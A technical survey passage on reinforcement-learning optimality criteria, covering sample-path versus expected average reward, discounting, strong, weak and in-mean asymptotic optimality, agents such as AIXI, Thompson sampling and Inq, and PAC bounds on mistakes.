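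For stationary policies, which choose their action from the current state alone, judging by expected or realised average reward usually leads to the same conclusion. *Sample-path and variance minimization of Markov control processes with average cost criteria* (Hernandez-Lerma, Vega-Amaya and Carrasco, 2000) proves that, under suitable conditions, a stationary policy is optimal for the realised average exactly when it is optimal for the expected average. It also shows that one of these optimal policies has the smallest variance, so variance can be used to choose among them. The agreement is plausible because a stationary policy turns the process into a Markov chain. If that chain keeps returning to the same set of states from any start, its realised average converges to a constant, which must also be the limit of the expected average.

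Conditions are necessary because the chain may start in a state it never returns to, or drift away through infinitely many states at ever higher cost. Lasserre (1999), in *Sample-path average optimality for Markov control processes*, assumed very little about the process and obtained optimality for almost all starting states under the policy's own long-run distribution. Hernández-Lerma (1993), in *Existence of Average Optimal Policies in Markov Control Processes*, assumed that costs grow without bound outside any compact set, so drifting away leads to high costs. *Denumerable controlled Markov chains with average reward criterion* instead uses a Lyapunov function, which tends to decrease along a run and so limits drift. Under that condition, stationary policies that solve the standard equation for the average reward are optimal on almost every run.

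The agreement does not extend to policies that use their history, as every learning agent does. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. A policy can reproduce the earlier example with bad blocks by pulling the second lever throughout block $n$ with probability $1/n$. Its expected average converges to 1, which is optimal, but its realised average never converges. The policy causes these losses itself, whereas the environment caused those in the earlier example and no policy could avoid them. The policy therefore rightly fails Ryabko and Hutter's criterion.

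The upper bound holds for every policy. The previous section showed that in an ergodic Markov decision process, the probability that the average reward is noticeably above the best long-run average falls exponentially in $m$, whatever the agent does. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the upper average of any policy is almost surely at most the best long-run average. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* gives a more detailed result of this kind for weakly communicating processes, which may also have some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. It describes a fixed polytope, a region with flat faces, of possible long-run frequencies of state-action pairs. Each point in the polytope is attained by some policy, and under any policy the probability that the observed frequencies are further than a given distance from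 the polytope falls exponentially. When the state and action determine the reward, the average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so its maximum over the polytope is also the upper bound for realised averages.

The difference between the criteria also matters when a policy must keep a cost within a limit. *Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* compares a limit on the expected average cost with one that the average cost itself must meet with probability one. The two limits are equivalent for certain classes of processes but lead to different optimal policies in many others. If the rewards in the coin-flip example are replaced by costs, action B meets a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost, but its realised cost exceeds that limit in half of all runs.

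### When discounted reward has the same limit

Ryabko and Hutter chose the plain average as their measure. Hutter's 2006 theorems on single reward sequences show how much this choice matters. As the first section reported, the average reward and the discounted future reward have the same limit if both limits exist. Whether one limit implies the existence of the other depends on the ratio

$$c_k=\frac{k\,\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k},$$

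where $\gamma_k$ is the weight of step $k$ and $\Gamma_k$ the total weight from step $k$ on. Hutter calls $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ the quasi-horizon. It is the number of steps for which the remaining weight would last if every step used up as much as step $k$ does. The ratio $c_k$ is thus the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon.

If $c_k$ stays bounded, meaning that the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, convergence of the average reward implies convergence of the discounted reward. If $1/c_k$ stays bounded, convergence of the discounted reward implies convergence of the average. Both theorems assume that the weights never increase.

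| Weight of step $k$ | $c_k$ for large $k$ | Average converges, so discounted reward does | Discounted reward converges, so average does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95^k$ | $0.05k$ | not always | yes |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | about 1 | yes | yes |
| $k^{-3/2}$ | about ½ | yes | yes |
| $1/(k\ln^2k)$ | about $1/\ln k$ | yes | not always |

To prove the first implication, Hutter writes the discounted reward as a weighted combination of the averages up to each later step and subtracts the contribution of the steps before $k$. If all averages from step $k-1$ on are within $\varepsilon$ of their limit, the discounted reward is within $(1+2c_k)\varepsilon$ of that limit. At step 1,000, this bound is about $3\varepsilon$ for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ and $101\varepsilon$ for the weights $0.95^k$. For the latter, the bound grows with every further step.

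Two reward sequences show how the implications fail. The first consists of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Its average converges to ½ because each run becomes short compared with everything before it. But under geometric discounting the horizon is fixed, so the runs eventually outgrow it and the discounted reward keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1. In the second sequence, each run is twice as long as the previous one, as in the example at the start of this section. The average swings between ⅓ and ⅔ forever, but the discounted reward under the weights $1/(k\ln^2k)$ converges to ½ because its horizon covers more and more runs.

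The assumption that weights never increase is also necessary. In Hutter's example, the weights fall roughly like $1/k^2$ but oscillate in step with the first sequence, so the zeros get more weight than the ones. The average reward still converges to ½, but the discounted reward converges to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi$, or about 0.18.

These theorems hold for any single sequence of rewards, so we can apply them to each run of Ryabko and Hutter's policy. The policy's realised average reward converges to $V^*_\nu$ in almost every run, so its realised discounted reward does too if the weights are $1/(k(k+1))$ or any others for which $c_k$ is bounded. Under the same weights, its discounted value, which is the expectation of the realised discounted reward given the history, also converges to $V^*_\nu$ almost surely. Neither conclusion follows with geometric discounting.

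But $V^*_\nu$ is the best long-run average, and an agent may be able to get a higher discounted value from its present position. In the environment with the single bonus, an agent that never claims the bonus has a discounted value of 0.5 at every step, equal to $V^*_\nu$. Under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, claiming it at step $k$ would bring a reward of 1 for about half of the remaining weight, raising the value to about 0.75. The agent could therefore always increase its discounted value by claiming the bonus, even though its realised average is already the best possible.

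## Value from the present step on: strong, weak and in-mean asymptotic optimality

The agent that never claims its bonus fails the criterion of asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this criterion if it eventually makes the best of its situation, however it got there. The criterion doesn't compare the agent with one that avoided earlier mistakes, so an agent can meet it even in environments with traps. Several agents meet some version of it in the class of all computable environments.

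### The gap between two values

As before, $V^{\pi}_{\mu,k}$ is the discounted value of policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ from step $k$ on, given the history so far. $V^*_{\mu,k}$ is the highest value that any policy could still reach from the same history. The quantity that has to converge is the gap

$$g_k = V^*_{\mu,k}-V^{\pi}_{\mu,k},$$

where the history comes from $\pi$ acting in $\mu$. Both values are expectations of future reward, but they depend on the history, so $g_k$ is a random variable between 0 and 1. A policy can be asymptotically optimal for an environment class in four senses. In every environment of the class,

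- strongly: $g_k\to0$ with probability one;
- weakly: $(g_1+\dots+g_m)/m\to0$ with probability one;
- in mean: $\mathbb{E}[g_k]\to0$;
- in probability: for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that $g_k>\varepsilon$ tends to 0.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the strong and weak versions. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) added the in-mean and in-probability versions, which are equivalent because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. None of the versions concerns realised reward. For example, if rewards are coin flips and the discount factor is ½, the gap is zero at every step, but the realised discounted reward from the present step on never converges.

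The discounted theorem of 2002 used a similar gap but a stricter premise. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, a self-optimising policy has to close the gap on every possible history, whoever chose the actions. An asymptotically optimal policy only has to close it on the histories it produces itself, so it can rely on its own exploration. The 2002 theorem therefore doesn't extend to asymptotic optimality: even if some policy is asymptotically optimal for a class, the mixture policy may not be, because it may never collect the evidence that the other policy relies on.

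### How the versions relate

A two-lever bandit is enough to distinguish strong, weak and in-mean asymptotic optimality. One lever always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the discount is geometric with $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent is certain to pull the worse lever at the present step, its value is at least 0.1 below the optimal value.

Suppose a policy pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise. It makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so the average gap tends to zero and the policy is weakly optimal. But the gap is 0.1 or more at every power of two, so the policy isn't strongly optimal. These steps are fixed in advance, so the expected gap doesn't tend to zero either, and the policy isn't optimal in mean.

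A second policy pulls the worse lever with probability $1/k$ at step $k$, independently each time. Since the sum of the $1/k$ is infinite, it almost surely makes infinitely many bad pulls. It is still strongly optimal, because the value averages over the policy's own future random choices. A bad pull that the policy has not yet decided on is weighted by its probability, so the value at step $k$ is within $1/k$ of the optimal value.

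The third policy, from the previous section, pulls the worse lever throughout block $n$ with probability $1/n$, where each block is twice as long as the last. The expected gap tends to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But infinitely many blocks are bad, and the gap is close to 1 for most of each bad block. The average gap is about ½ when a long bad block ends, so the policy is not weakly optimal.

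Strong optimality implies all the other versions. Weak optimality and optimality in mean don't imply each other, and both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a serious mistake at step t to go to zero as t grows, while weak optimality requires the fraction of steps with serious mistakes to go to zero.

### Three limits on what policies can achieve

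Lattimore and Hutter proved three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. For a given policy, each proof constructs an environment containing a higher reward that the policy never finds.

For any computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose $\gamma=0.95$ and the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 while "down" gives 0. At the start of a run of six downs, the policy's value is at most 0.37, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly optimal policy therefore makes no such runs after some step $T$. A second environment is identical except that, in the first run of six downs after step $T$, the sixth down gives 1, as does every later down. The policy never makes that run, so its value stays at 0.5 or below, while always choosing down has a value of at least $0.95^5$, or 0.77.

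A policy that acts at random can avoid this problem because it need not have such a step $T$. Suppose it chooses down with probability $k^{-1/6}$ at step $k$, independently each time. This probability tends to zero, so the gap in the original environment does too. But a run of six downs starts at step $k$ with probability about $1/k$, and these probabilities have an infinite sum, so such runs almost surely occur infinitely often. Convergence is slow, and at step one million the policy still chooses down with probability 10%.

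The second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in such a large class. If a program computes the policy, an environment can run the same program, give reward 0 for the action the policy would choose and give reward 1 for any other. The gap is then 1 at every step. Leike showed that a weakly optimal agent can still be limit computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

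The third result concerns the discount $1/(k(k+1))$, under which the effective horizon equals the agent's age. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under this discount. In one environment, the action up gives a reward of ½ and down gives ¼. If a policy chose down throughout the steps from $t$ to $2t$ for infinitely many $t$, its average gap would be at least 1/64 infinitely often. A weakly optimal policy therefore stops making such long runs after some step. In a modified environment where one more such run unlocks a reward of 1, always choosing down has a value of at least 0.625, because the steps from $t$ to $2t$, which give ¼ each, carry half of the remaining weight. The policy never unlocks the reward, so its value stays at 0.5 or below.

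The same kind of discount made learning possible in ergodic Markov decision processes, where a growing horizon gives the agent time to explore a fixed set of states. In the class of all computable environments, a more farsighted agent must also consider ever longer sequences of actions that might lead to higher reward, and testing them takes up a constant fraction of its lifetime.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents fail

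Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a small example to show that this failure doesn't require an adversarial prior like the dogmatic one.

Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. In environment $\nu_i$, action 1 gives 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on. In $\nu_\infty$ it gives 0 forever. The agent starts with weight ½ on $\nu_\infty$ and weight $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ on each $\nu_i$, for $i=0,1,2,\dots$, and its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, trying action 1 once has an expected value of

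$$0.25\cdot1+0.75\cdot0.9\cdot0.5=0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores.

Suppose it also tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every $\nu_i$ with $i\le100$, and the weight of $\nu_\infty$ rises to 102/103. Another attempt, now or at any later step, has a value of at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455,$$

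which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. The agent therefore makes at most one failed attempt from step 100 on and then never tries action 1 again. If the true environment is some $\nu_i$ with $i$ beyond its last attempt, its gap is ½ at every step from $i$ on, so it isn't even weakly optimal.

This is the right decision by the agent's own beliefs, because they give at most a 1% chance that action 1 will ever yield reward, and each test loses reward. Asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment of the class, even those the agent gives very little weight, so it can require exploration that is expected to lose more reward than it gains.

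### Agents that meet the criterion

Several methods make an agent explore enough. Their guarantees differ in the environment class they cover, how fast the effective horizon may grow, and which version of optimality they establish.

| Agent | Environment class | Effective horizon | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic agent | finite | constant | gap vanishes; in stochastic environments with high probability |
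| Burst explorer | all deterministic computable | constant | weak |
| BayesExp | countable | grows more slowly than age | weak |
| Thompson sampling | countable | any | in mean |
| Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner | countable | bounded | strong |

#### Optimism in a finite class

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, studied an optimistic agent. The agent selects the environment that offers the highest value among all deterministic environments consistent with its history, and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts this environment, the agent rules it out and selects again.

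In a finite class, the agent can remove environments only finitely often. After the last removal it follows a hypothesis $\nu^*$ whose predictions always come true, so its value in the true environment $\mu$ equals the value that $\nu^*$ promises. The true environment is still on the list, and the agent chose $\nu^*$ because no listed environment offers more. The agent's value is therefore at least $V^*_\mu$. From some step on, it acts exactly optimally. (The next section counts the steps before that.)

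In a stochastic environment, an observation may make a hypothesis unlikely without contradicting it. The agent therefore removes a hypothesis when the probability it gives to the history falls below $z$ times the highest probability that any hypothesis gives. After an unlucky start, the agent may remove the true environment. By Doob's inequality, each false hypothesis causes this with probability at most $z$. In a class of $N$ environments, the gap therefore vanishes with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$, which is 99% for eleven environments and $z=0.001$.

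The environments $\nu_i$ from the previous example show why a finite class matters. At step $n$, $\nu_n$ is still consistent with the history, and in it the agent can earn a reward of 1 from now on. If the true environment is $\nu_\infty$, the optimist therefore takes action 1, receives 0 and turns to $\nu_{n+1}$. It repeats this forever and earns nothing, although action 0 would give it ½ at every step. This is the opposite of the Bayes-optimal agent's mistake, which is to give up on action 1 too early. Sunehag and Hutter do extend their result to compact classes, which can be infinite but in which finitely many environments approximate all the others.

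#### Bursts of exploration

For the class of all deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that usually acts as if the true environment is the first one on a fixed list that is consistent with its history. At each step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts exploring, which means acting at random for the next $\log k$ steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for about 95 of its first million steps on average. Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one.

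The agent changes its hypothesis only finitely often, because it never moves past the true environment on the list. Suppose the final hypothesis led to a noticeable gap during a fraction of steps that doesn't vanish. Then infinitely many bursts would begin at such steps. Because the horizon is constant, the bursts eventually become longer than the horizon. In each of these longer bursts, the random actions have the same small positive chance of matching the optimal policy for a whole horizon, so sooner or later they would match it, and the agent would see something that contradicts the hypothesis. The final hypothesis is never contradicted, so the gap it causes must vanish on average. The bursts take up a vanishing fraction of time.

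BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced later and Leike revised, explores by choosing informative actions, which is less wasteful than acting at random. It measures the information gained over a stretch of history by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's weights after and before that stretch, which is large when the observations change the agent's beliefs a lot. If the expected gain from the best exploratory plan exceeds a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp follows that plan for an effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

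BayesExp explores rarely because the information it can expect to gain is limited. Under the agent's initial beliefs, the expected total gain cannot exceed the entropy of its initial weights. For 1,024 equally weighted environments, the entropy is 10 bits, so the expected number of exploration bursts with an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits each is at most 1,000. When BayesExp isn't exploring, no plan has a large expected information gain, so its predictions are accurate even for actions it doesn't take. The proof of weak optimality covers stochastic environments, but it requires the horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise a single burst could take up a constant fraction of the agent's life.

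#### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing one environment at random according to the agent's current weights. The agent follows the best policy for that environment over a horizon that covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight, then draws again. The fraction $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero over time. Leike and colleagues proved that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of stochastic environments.

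The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about the consequences of its own policy become accurate. Suppose two environments, the true one $\mu$ and a candidate $\rho$, each keep a weight of at least 0.1. The agent then has a chance of at least 0.01 of drawing either of them twice in a row and following its optimal policy for two horizons. If $\mu$ and $\rho$ disagreed about the results of such a policy, at least 1% of the disagreement would show up in the predictions about the agent's own future. These predictions converge, so the disagreement must vanish. With $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ as the optimal policies for the two environments, it follows that

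$$V^{\pi_\mu}_\mu\approx V^{\pi_\mu}_\rho\le V^{\pi_\rho}_\rho\approx V^{\pi_\rho}_\mu .$$

The best policy for the candidate is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment too. The agent doesn't need to know which environment is true, as long as each policy it might follow has nearly the same value in all the environments it is likely to draw.

This result holds for any discount, including $1/(k(k+1))$, for which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Under that discount and with $\varepsilon_t=0.1$, the agent follows a sampled environment for about nine times its current age. Experiments this long are compatible with optimality in mean, which only requires their probability to vanish, as with the bad blocks above.

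Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, however, and Leike and colleagues give a counterexample with geometric discounting. In the starting state of environment $\nu_\infty$, the agent can take action $\beta$ for a reward of ½ and stay there, or take action $\alpha$ for a reward of 0 and move to a side state. From the side state, $\beta$ leads back and a second $\alpha$ takes the agent further away, both without reward. In $\nu_k$, two $\alpha$'s in a row lead to a better reward after step $k$.

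If $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment, the agent can never rule out every $\nu_k$, because $k$ may still lie in the future. It therefore keeps sampling some $\nu_k$, taking the first $\alpha$ and entering the side state. Turning back at once would then have a value of $\gamma/2$, but the agent is committed to the sampled plan and takes the second $\alpha$, which lowers its value to at most $\gamma^2/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the gap is at least 0.045. This almost surely happens infinitely often, although with decreasing probability at any one step. The gap arises only after the agent has begun the experiment, because before that the value still averages over the likely case that it won't experiment.

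Another of their examples shows that an agent may have to give up a lot of reward early on to be optimal in the limit. In a class of 1,000 bandits, lever 1 gives a reward of 0.95 in every bandit, one of 1,000 other levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls lever 1 forever and stays 0.05 below the optimum. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, and nearly all of them give 0. Only Thompson sampling meets the criterion, but the Bayes-optimal agent collects far more reward over any moderate lifetime.

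#### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

It was not known whether any policy could be strongly optimal in the full computable class until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) explores to gain information, as BayesExp does, but never commits to finishing an experiment.

For every length $m$, Inq works out the $m$-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. At each step it may take the next action of such an expedition, whether the expedition would begin now or began up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes that action with probability

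$$\rho=\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot\text{expected information gain}\Bigr\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The upper limits $1/(m^2(m+1))$, added up over all lengths and starting points, come to exactly 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

To complete an expedition of $m$ steps, Inq has to choose it at random $m$ times in a row, which happens with probability $\rho^m$. The expected information gain from completing it is at least $\rho/\eta$. Because the prior has finite entropy, the total expected information gain is finite, and so is the expected sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over the agent's lifetime. So $\rho$ converges to zero with probability one. Eventually even the most informative expeditions yield almost no new information, so Inq correctly predicts the results of any plan of a given length. The total probability of exploration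 also goes to zero, and Inq's value approaches the optimum.

In the counterexample to Thompson sampling, Inq would also take the first $\alpha$ infinitely often. But in the side state it would decide again and almost always turn back, so its value there would stay close to $\gamma/2$.

The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for every $\varepsilon$ some fixed number of steps covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies this. If the horizon grows, the number of steps Inq has to predict may increase faster than Inq can learn, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. The prior must also have finite entropy, so AIXI's usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ have to be changed slightly, to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ before normalisation.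 No strongly optimal policy for the full class is computable, not even a random one, so Inq isn't either.

The proof gives no useful convergence rate. Inq takes the next action of a given ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100, so the probability that it completes the whole expedition this way is at most about $4\times10^{-31}$. Other expeditions or ordinary actions may lead to the same discoveries much sooner, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

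Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of Inq in simple grid-worlds. Each grid had a single dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was in the dispenser's cell. They compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids and averaged the results over 50 simulations. The discount factor was 0.99, $\eta$ was 1, and all agents planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures per decision. The three agents performed about equally well on the small grid, but on the large one Inq matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling.

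Their explanation is that Thompson sampling often draws an environment whose dispenser lies beyond the six-step planning horizon. It then has no reward to plan for and moves at random, whereas the other two agents always have an incentive to visit new cells. The result therefore reflects information-seeking under a short planning horizon more than the difference between strong and weak optimality. BayesExp, which has only the weak guarantee, did just as well. The paper describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal too, but the 2016 proof covers only optimality in mean, and Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

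#### Newer results

All these agents are model-based, meaning they keep explicit hypotheses about the environment and plan with them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that instead directly predicts the distribution of future reward for each action. AIQI is the first model-free agent with a proof of this kind in general environments. The proof establishes strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, which allows a small permanent gap $\varepsilon$, under the grain-of-truth condition that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the truth it has to learn.

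Grain-of-truth conditions are harder to satisfy when the environment contains other learning agents, because each agent's hypotheses have to cover the others' behaviour. Leike constructed a class that achieves this and showed that, in it, agents based on Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents that also predict their own actions. Under a grain-of-truth condition, these agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs. This is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because an agent can be right about everything it observes and still be wrong about the results of actions it never takes.

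### What the criterion overlooks in a trap

The gap $g_k$ compares the agent only with policies that start from the same history, so it is zero for an agent that has gone through the wrong door. An agent that destroys itself at the first step is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, because it then receives 0 whatever it does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on Inq.

Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. The two-door example supports their view, since no learning method could reliably avoid the wrong door, and a criterion that required it would be impossible to satisfy. The objection also loses its force in a class without traps, because an agent that makes the best of every situation can work its way back to a good one. The section after next derives sublinear regret from optimality in mean, under a suitable assumption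 about recovery.

The criterion doesn't penalise an agent for falling into a trap, and Leike and colleagues noted that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, since it might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim in the 2020 paper.

They call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring from which some computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. For a strongly optimal agent, every event then almost surely either happens or stops being accessible. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent almost surely ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy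 itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary power to act could normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent tries every plan infinitely often in any situation that recurs forever. Suppose instead that the agent carries out a certain plan in such a situation only nine times. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so it sees the same history in both environments. In the second one, its value stays below 1 although a value of 1 is always achievable. It would therefore fail in a computable environment, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

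If each attempt destroys the agent with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, covering only dangers that remain accessible during a positive fraction of all steps. According to the paper, all known asymptotically optimal agents for general environments, including Thompson sampling, try everything in this way even if the environment contains a heaven.

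The theorem also applies to dangers for which the agent has excellent evidence, so the reply that nobody can avoid unknown traps is not a full answer. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not be certain. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, because some computable environment agrees with all past evidence and rewards the next jump.

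The theorem gives no time limit, and exploration becomes rarer as the agent learns, so destruction might come only after an astronomically long time. The argument also requires an environment class that contains the second environment, with its sudden reward for the tenth attempt. An agent whose prior knowledge excludes such environments can be asymptotically optimal in its smaller class without making the attempt. Cohen and colleagues add that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable in this light. That defence depends on AIXI's prior, since a dogmatic prior makes it avoid harmless actions just as firmly.

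### Exploring with a mentor

An agent without such prior knowledge can still get help from someone who has it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, for example a human, choose the action. It does this more often when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy. When it isn't exploring, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

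Mentee's guarantee compares its performance with its mentor's instead of the optimal policy's. If the horizon is bounded and the agent's prior covers both the true environment and the mentor's policy, then in the limit Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. The mentor need not be near optimal. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

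The mentor must avoid the dangers but need not recognise all of them. A pilot who doesn't know that a sequence of manoeuvres is fatal may still never perform it, because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer a mentor who chooses the exploratory actions to one who only vetoes dangerous ones, unless the mentor can be trusted to spot every risk as it arises.

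## Number of mistakes with high probability

Asymptotic optimality guarantees that an agent's value eventually approaches the optimal value, but it puts no limit on the number of bad decisions before that. Many results in reinforcement learning bound this number directly. Fix an accuracy $\varepsilon$, and call step $k$ a mistake if the gap $g_k$ between the optimal value and the agent's value exceeds $\varepsilon$. Let $L_\varepsilon$ be the number of mistakes in an infinite run. A policy has sample complexity $\Lambda$ if, in every environment of the class,

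$$P(L_\varepsilon>\Lambda)\le\delta .$$

A policy has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal at all but $\Lambda$ steps.

A strongly asymptotically optimal policy also makes only finitely many mistakes for each $\varepsilon$, with probability one, so for any single environment some $\Lambda$ satisfies the inequality. But $\Lambda$ can differ between environments, and the proof of strong optimality need not give its value, whereas a PAC bound gives one explicit value for the whole class.

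The results below for general environments assume geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$. This report scales values to lie between 0 and 1, so its formulas look different from those in the original papers, which use unnormalised values of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Counting contradictions

The simplest bound is for the optimistic agent of Sunehag and Hutter in a class of $N$ deterministic environments. This agent follows the most promising environment consistent with its history until an observation contradicts that environment. Let $\ell = \lceil \ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma \rceil$ be the number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains.

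Suppose the current hypothesis $\nu^*$ survives the next $\ell$ steps. During those steps the agent receives exactly the rewards that $\nu^*$ predicts, and later rewards can change its value by at most $\varepsilon$. Since no consistent environment promises more than $\nu^*$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu,k}\;\ge\;V^*_{\nu^*,k}-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V^*_{\mu,k}-\varepsilon .$$

So a mistake can occur only in the last $\ell$ steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, and the true one always stays, so the agent makes at most $(N-1)\ell$ mistakes. This bound holds with certainty rather than only with high probability.

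With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\ell$ is 45, so the bound for eleven environments is 450 mistakes. If the environments are eleven of the locks described earlier, with codes of 20 digits, an unlucky agent enters ten wrong codes first and makes nearly 200 mistakes. For all 1,048,576 such locks, the bound is about 47 million, and no agent could do far better.

The agent's rule does not involve $\varepsilon$, so the bound holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds only 13 or 14 steps per contradiction.

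### Finite classes of stochastic environments

Sunehag and Hutter left finite bounds for stochastic environments to later work. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proved such a bound for an agent called MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning). MERL takes as input $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and a list of $N$ environments of any kind, with or without traps.

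MERL takes the optimal policy for each environment still on the list and compares its values in all these environments over the next $d=\ln(8/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $d$ is about 88. If the largest difference in value for any of these policies exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows the policy with that difference for $d$ steps to find out which values are right. Otherwise it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first environment on the list. That policy is then within $5\varepsilon/8$ of optimal, because the true environment gives all these policies nearly the same values as the first environment does.

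In a small Markov decision process, an agent can estimate each transition probability by visiting the same state many times. In a general environment no history occurs twice, so MERL tests predictions of reward instead. After each exploration phase, it compares the discounted reward it received with the highest and lowest predictions. The true expectation lies between these predictions, so at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon/8$.

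For each environment, MERL adds up how far the received reward fell below its prediction when that was the highest, and how far it rose above its prediction when that was the lowest. For the true environment these differences have expectation zero, so their sum is a martingale. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, after $E$ phases it very probably stays below

$$\sqrt{2E\ln(E/\delta_1)},$$

where $\delta_1$ is a small number that depends on $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and $N$. MERL removes an environment when its sum reaches this threshold. With $\delta_1=0.0001$, an environment that overestimates the reward by 0.4 on average lasts for about 180 phases. If it overestimates by only 0.04, it lasts for about 24,000.

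With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of mistakes is at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\ln^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The proof also has to count some steps at which MERL isn't exploring. The agent's value includes its own future behaviour, so it can be more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal just because an exploration phase is likely to start soon. There can't be many such steps, because a likely exploration phase soon happens, and the number of exploration phases is bounded.

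For eleven environments, $\gamma=0.95$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the expression above is about 1.3 million. The theorem's bound, with all its constants, is about $3\times10^{13}$. This bound is useful for showing how the number of mistakes grows, but not for predicting that number.

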